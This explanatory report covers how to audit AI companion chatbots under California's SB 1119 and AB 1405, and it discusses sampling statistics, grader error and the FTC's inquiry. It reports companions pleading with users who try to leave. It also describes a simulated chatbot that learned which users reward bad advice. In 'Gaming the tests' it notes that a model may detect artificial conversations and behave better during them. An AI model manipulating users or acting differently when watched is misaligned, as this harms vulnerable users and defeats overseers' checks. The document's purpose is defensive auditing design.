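Lawsuits are slower than rules and bind only the company that loses or settles. Their remedies can also fail to address the conduct that led to the suit. Florida has asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent, among other things. Such an order could change the company's advertising without changing how ChatGPT answers someone who says goodbye. The states could ask that any settlement include specific rules of conduct and the tests for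 them.

Consumer-protection law also gives operators a reason to stay vague. If a company publishes a rule that its companion won't pressure users to stay, and the companion then pleads with a third of departing users, a state can argue that the company deceived them. Deception is much harder to prove against a company that promises only to put wellbeing first. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by requiring every operator to publish rules specific enough to check.

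## Audits that can show whether the rules are kept

A published rule protects users only if someone outside the company checks whether the companion follows it. An auditor can check three different things:

- A controls audit examines the company's policies, records and internal procedures.
- A behavioural audit tests what the companion says and does in conversations.
- An outcome audit examines what happens to users, such as how much they spend, whether they manage to leave when they try, and whether they see less of other people.

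Suppose the operator of a companion called Clover promises that it won't plead with users who say goodbye. A controls audit finds a written policy, a manager responsible for it and a signed test report for every release. Clover could still plead with one in ten departing users if the company's tests used only a few stock phrases. OpenAI had standard tests and expert reviewers, yet still released the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

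A behavioural audit would detect the pleading but not a harm that no reply reveals, for example if users gradually stopped seeing their friends even though Clover ended every chat politely. An outcome audit might detect that change, but it would be hard to tell whether Clover caused it, since people who are losing touch with friends may also be more likely to use a companion.

### What California's audit covers

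SB 1119, California's law on companions and children, requires a controls audit, which the text reproduced by GovBuddy defines as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems". The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the companion's public release if that is later. Further audits are due every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children.

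The auditor's report must describe the operator's policies for meeting each requirement, its measures against harm, and the senior staff responsible. It must also explain any material deviation from the law and include documentation of how the measures were tested to see if they work. But the act doesn't require the auditor to run those tests, so an auditor could apparently complete the audit by reading the operator's results, without talking to the companion.

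Within 90 days, the operator must write a high-level summary of the audit report and post it on its website. Parents and the rest of the public will see only this summary. The operator must also send the state's attorney general a fuller summary that includes any material deviations. An officer must attest that the fuller summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can obtain the report itself only "for cause" and must keep it confidential.

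The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a stronger, earlier version of the bill. That version required annual audits, with every report going to the attorney general, who could share the reports with researchers under confidentiality agreements. The attorney general would also have written regulations for the audits and published a yearly report about them. The final act contains none of these provisions.

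### Which operators are exempt

Until 2032, operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous calendar year are exempt from the audit. Character.AI's revenue of $5.3 million in August 2026 works out to about $64 million a year, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The exemption probably covers most companies that sell only companions, but not OpenAI, Google or Meta, whose revenue is far above the threshold.

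Revenue is a poor guide to danger, although there is a reasonable argument for sparing small companies. American Innovators Network commented that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. But in the simulated suicidal crises, Replika and the Character.AI characters did far worse than most of the general assistants. When Character.AI announced its sale, its chief executive said the new owner was "committed to upholding those standards" of safety (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). Unless revenue grows enormously, nobody will have to audit that commitment before 2032.

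A second exemption has no end date. The audit requirement applies only to operators that allow children to use their companions, so an adults-only app is exempt however much it earns. When a company needs an audit, the auditor checks only whether it meets its duties towards children, so no audit under this act will examine whether a companion exploits an attached adult.

A small operator could instead commission a behavioural audit of the few rules that matter most. Sending a companion several hundred goodbyes costs much less than reviewing a company's records, and it gives better evidence about how the companion treats someone who wants to leave.

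### Who may carry out the audit

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section. The second applies if AB 1405, a separate act on AI auditors, becomes law and takes effect by January 1, 2027. AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Most California acts take effect on the following January 1 unless they are urgency measures, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) listed an earlier version of the bill as non-urgent. The second version of the audit section should therefore apply.

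That version omits several safeguards. The first would have banned any payment that depends on the audit's results and required the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 covers some of the same ground with general rules for registered auditors:

- They may not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which would presumably rule out a bonus for a clean report.
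- They may not audit their own work.
- They may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the company during the previous 12 months.
- Their reports must state what they could not assess and where they lacked evidence or access.

Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own professional standards.

These rules bind registered auditors, but the state has until January 1, 2029 to open the register. The first audits of existing companions are due the same day, so an operator that finishes its audit in 2028 could apparently use an auditor who isn't bound by the rules. SB 1119 would still call for an "independent third-party auditor", but it doesn't specify what independence requires. Legislators could fix this by applying AB 1405's independence rules to every audit under SB 1119, including those finished before the register opens.

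The governor signed SB 813 on the same day as AB 1405. SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, CIO Dive reported. These organisations could offer the behavioural tests that SB 1119 leaves out, although that act does not require operators to buy them.

### How to audit a companion's behaviour

A behavioural audit of Clover's promise could proceed as follows:

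1. The auditor writes down what counts as pleading, and how many failures Clover may have, before seeing any replies.
2. The auditor creates test users. Scripted users send the same lines to every product, which makes comparisons fair. Simulated users, played by a language model, can react to what Clover writes and so follow a conversation wherever it leads.
3. Each test user builds up a history with Clover over many sessions, including some with quarrels, bad news or long absences.
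4. The auditor tests the live product through ordinary paid accounts and doesn't tell the operator when.
5. At least two people rate the replies without knowing which product or version wrote them.
6. If software rates the rest, the auditor compares its ratings with the human ones, separately for each kind of reply.

Auditors can easily skimp on the third step. In the real conversations that Chu and colleagues studied, the median Replika chat had 30 turns, but the average had 564 because a few were very long. The shorter half of the 47 chats contained at most about 720 of the 26,492 turns, or 3%. An auditor who tested only conversations of up to 30 turns would match the length of half the chats but miss the longer ones, in which Replika wrote nearly all its replies.

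The sixth step matters because a grader can look reliable overall and still mislabel the important replies. Gemini 3 Flash, which labelled the replies for Chu and colleagues, agreed with two human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other.

But the model found only 29% to 34% of the replies in which a chatbot set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user to help. When it did apply that label, it was right 85% to 92% of the time. The researchers therefore treat their figures for such replies as minimums. An auditor can make a rough correction:

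true rate = rate the grader reports × share of its labels that are right ÷ share of real cases it finds

Suppose a grader flags referrals in 6% of replies, 90% of the replies it flags are real referrals, and it finds 30% of all real referrals. The true rate is then about 18% (6% × 0.9 ÷ 0.3). Without this correction, an audit would fail a companion for giving too few referrals when it had given three times as many as the grader counted. If the grader missed pleading at the same rate, a bad companion would pass because most of its pleading would go uncounted.

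Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled a fifth of the data and agreed with Gemini on 75.6% of the chatbots' replies, and the main results held with either model. But two language models may overlook the same things, so an auditor who adds a second model still needs human ratings.

### Public benchmarks and companies' own tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that anyone can put to different models. In *INTIMA* (2025), Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite wrote 368 prompts covering 31 kinds of companionship behaviour, then sorted models' answers by whether they reinforced companionship, maintained boundaries or did neither. Reinforcing answers were much more common in all four model families they tested: Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

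A reinforcing answer isn't necessarily a fault either. Someone who chose a companion wants warmth, and a model that reminded users of its limits every time they confided in it would score well on boundaries but be a poor companion. *EUDAIMONIA*, which counts engagement hooks, comes closer to testing the rule on leaving because it looks for particular tactics.

OpenAI has its own test of emotional reliance. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 97% of difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. It said the test would become part of its standard safety checks for new models. But OpenAI chose the conversations, defined the desired response and used an automated grader, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have scored the replies the same way.

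Benchmarks usually test a model on its own, whereas users talk to a product that adds a persona, hidden instructions and memories. A model that passes can behave differently when instructed to play a jealous boyfriend. Developers can also train on published questions. SB 1119 partly accounts for this by requiring an operator that relies only on public benchmarks in its risk assessment to justify running no other evaluations.

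### How many conversations are enough

A companion that misbehaves rarely may pass a short test by luck. If each test conversation is independent, then:

chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − fault rate)^number of conversations

If a fault occurs 1% of the time, an auditor who checks 300 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the auditor sees no faults, the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of conversations. If 1,200 conversations contain no faults, for example, the rate is probably below 0.25%. If users say goodbye a million times a day, there could still be up to 2,500 bad replies daily.

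A pass mark needs the same scrutiny. Under the rule on leaving, a companion passes if it gives no more than two forbidden replies to 200 goodbyes. The table shows how often companions with different true fault rates would pass.

| True rate of forbidden replies | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 2% | 24% |
| 3% | 6% |

A companion exactly at the 1% limit would fail this test about one time in three, and one with a 2% failure rate would pass about one time in four. The test is good enough to catch an app that pleads with a third of its users. For closer cases, an auditor could send 1,000 goodbyes and allow up to 15 failures. The companion at 1% would then pass about 95% of the time, and the one at 2% about 15% of the time.

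These figures assume that the conversations are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 1,200 conversations come from 12 scripts, each run 100 times. If Clover handles one run of a script well, it will probably handle the next one well too. Statisticians allow for this with a simple formula:

effective number = total number ÷ (1 + (runs per script − 1) × correlation)

If an auditor runs 12 scripts 100 times each, and runs of the same script have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 conversations provide only about as much information as 110 independent ones. The highest plausible fault rate rises from 0.25% to about 2.7%. The auditor would therefore learn more by running 300 different scripts four times each.

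### Rare users and long relationships

Even a large, varied test can miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose Clover pleads in 30% of goodbyes from the 1% of users who are most attached, and never pleads with anyone else. Its overall rate is 0.3%, well below the limit, so it would usually pass. If the auditor instead sent 200 goodbyes from accounts that resembled those attached users, about 60 replies would be pleas.

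The pass mark should therefore apply separately to each group that might be treated differently, such as new users, long-standing users and the recently bereaved. But auditors can only test the groups they think of. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned by itself which users would reward bad advice. A real companion might respond to a cue that no auditor would think to include, so someone also needs to search the operator's records for unusual patterns.

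Long relationships are harder to test because an auditor can't quickly produce a year of history. The auditor could paste in old conversations, but the product may treat pasted text differently from memories it saved itself. The auditor could instead keep test accounts active for months between audits, with simulated users chatting every day. Fifty accounts would produce 9,000 daily sessions in 180 days, but only 50 relationships. If none of those relationships went wrong, as many as 6% of real ones still might. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 accounts.

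Operators could make this cheaper by loading invented histories into a private copy of the product, though the auditor would have to check that the copy behaves like the live version. Long-standing users could also volunteer their chats, but volunteers aren't typical users. The donated transcripts in the study by Chu and colleagues didn't record how each companion had been configured, so the operator would need to supply the settings with the user's consent.

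Lawmakers would also need to protect testers. An operator's terms may forbid false identities or automated accounts, and an operator that dislikes the results could close the test accounts or threaten to sue.

### What an outcome audit needs from the company

Outsiders can test what a companion writes, but they can't see who pays, who tries to leave or what the operator rewarded in training, so an audit of outcomes needs the operator's internal records. Chu and colleagues, for example, inferred response patterns from conversations and note that this method can't reveal a company's actual training objective.

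| Record | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| Usage logs | Whether people who try to cut down succeed, and what messages they get when they try |
| Spending by the heaviest users | How much revenue comes from a few people, and what happened in the chat before they paid |
| Training targets | Whether the operator rewarded long sessions, return visits or purchases |
| Records of experiments | Which versions the operator compared, what it measured and why it chose the winner |
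| Complaints and refunds | Which purchases people regret, and whether the operator knew |

Average spending can hide the exploitation of a small group of users. Suppose an operator earns $1 million a month from 100,000 users, a modest-looking average of $10 each. If 1,000 of those users pay $400 each, they supply 40% of the revenue, while everyone else pays about $6. Some of the 1,000 may be well-off people who enjoy buying outfits for a character, so the auditor would want to check whether their purchases cluster after quarrels or late at night.

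Shi and colleagues want regulators to make major AI platforms commission and publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with less human contact, more loneliness or weaker investment in relationships. Such audits would help spot problems, but they would find only correlations.

The operator's own A/B tests are better evidence, because the operator has already assigned users at random. If Clover's operator once tested a clingier farewell on half of 200,000 users, an auditor could compare how many people in each group later tried to delete the app, how many succeeded and what they spent. The auditor could also compare the heaviest users separately, since an average might hide the effects on them. Logs don't record loneliness, so the operator would have to survey random samples from both groups, including people who had left.

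Auditors need to read training targets alongside such results. Chu and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclosed rewards and policies often fail to predict how a model behaves once it is in use, so a harmless-looking target doesn't show that the product is safe.

Researchers outside the audit firm should be able to apply for the same records. A psychologist might notice that people's contact with friends falls after a particular feature arrives, which an audit firm checking a list of requirements could miss. California's legislators removed the bill's process for giving qualified researchers access to anonymised, aggregated audit data, and did not replace it in the final act.

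### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US government has already asked for many of these records. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they profit from engagement with their companion chatbots, approve characters, measure harm before and after release, and use what people say in conversations. Its questions focused on children and teenagers.

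The orders required companies to provide monthly statistics on complaints about their chatbots' output and lists of their most popular characters, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak said she had pressed for the study after reports that companies' own employees might have warned them that they weren't doing enough to protect young users. Testing the finished product can't reveal such warnings.

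The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave recipients 45 days to respond. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the agency can go to court if a company refuses, and a company can ask the agency to limit or cancel an order. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act gives the agency this power for studies rather than law enforcement, although a study can influence later cases. These studies usually end in a staff report with recommendations.

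More than a year later, the FTC does not appear to have published a report from the inquiry. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies but declined to give details. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) discusses AI agents that hacked websites and doesn't mention companions, so there is no good reason to treat that investigation as a result of the 2025 study.

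The inquiry shows that a regulator can demand the records an outcome audit needs. Users and outside researchers have gained little from it so far because they haven't seen the companies' answers. It was also a single request, and companions change every few weeks. Requiring companies to report a few figures each quarter, such as spending by the top 1% of users and the share of attempted cancellations that succeed, would be less thorough but more useful for noticing changes.

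### Gaming the tests

An operator that knows how an auditor tests can prepare for the audit. It might train Clover on the auditor's 200 goodbyes, or recognise test accounts and give them a politer version. A language model may also detect that a conversation is artificial and behave better, without anyone at the company intending it.

Auditors can make this harder by writing new scripts for every audit, keeping them secret and using accounts with ordinary devices and payment cards. They can also compare test results with real chats. If Clover pleads in 0.2% of test goodbyes but in 3% of a random sample of real ones, the test was either gamed or unrepresentative, and the operator shouldn't pass. The auditor must choose the sample of real chats, since a company that picks its own can leave out the bad ones.

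Auditors can keep their test scripts secret, but the operator should know exactly which replies are forbidden, just as drivers know the speed limit without knowing where the police will measure their speed.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under SB 1119, the operator chooses and pays its auditor, and will need another audit two years later. An auditor who writes a harsh report may not be hired for the next one, even if the contract doesn't tie payment to the findings. This gives the auditor a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in the operator's favour.

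AB 1405 reduces the danger in some ways. The state can remove auditors from the register for violations, people can report misconduct, and auditors can't retaliate against employees who do so. But the final act forbids the people working on an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company only while they are working on the audit, so a lead auditor could join the company's staff the week after signing the report. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

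A regulator could assign auditors from the register and collect their fees from operators through a common fund. Auditors would then have no reason to please a particular client. Assigning auditors would be slower, though, and an operator might get one who knows little about companions. A lighter remedy is to let operators choose their auditors but have a second team repeat a random tenth of the behavioural tests, so that an auditor who missed obvious failures would risk exposure.

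Publishing more of the report would help too. If the public summary had to give the number of conversations, the scripts' general subjects, the failures under each rule and the auditor's main limitations, outsiders could judge whether a pass meant much. None of this would require revealing trade secrets.

### Auditing without exposing users

A thorough outcome audit could itself harm users, because the records it needs include some of the most private things people have written. Each copy an auditor takes adds to the risk that someone steals the records or that a bankrupt company sells them.

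Auditors can answer most questions without anyone reading a conversation. For example, they can write a program that counts purchases made after quarrels, run it on the operator's computers and take away only the totals. The program should withhold totals for very small groups, because "one 15-year-old in this town mentioned self-harm" can identify a child without giving a name. When someone must read conversations, for instance to check whether a grader recognises pleading, the auditor can first ask users for permission and remove names and places.

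SB 1119 lets operators require auditors to work on the premises and restrict what auditors copy or write down, to protect privacy and trade secrets. Restrictions on taking chats away are sensible. But a company could also use limits on note-taking to stop an auditor from recording evidence that it broke the rules, so the auditor should always be free to keep the totals, the programs that produced them and a list of every request the operator refused.
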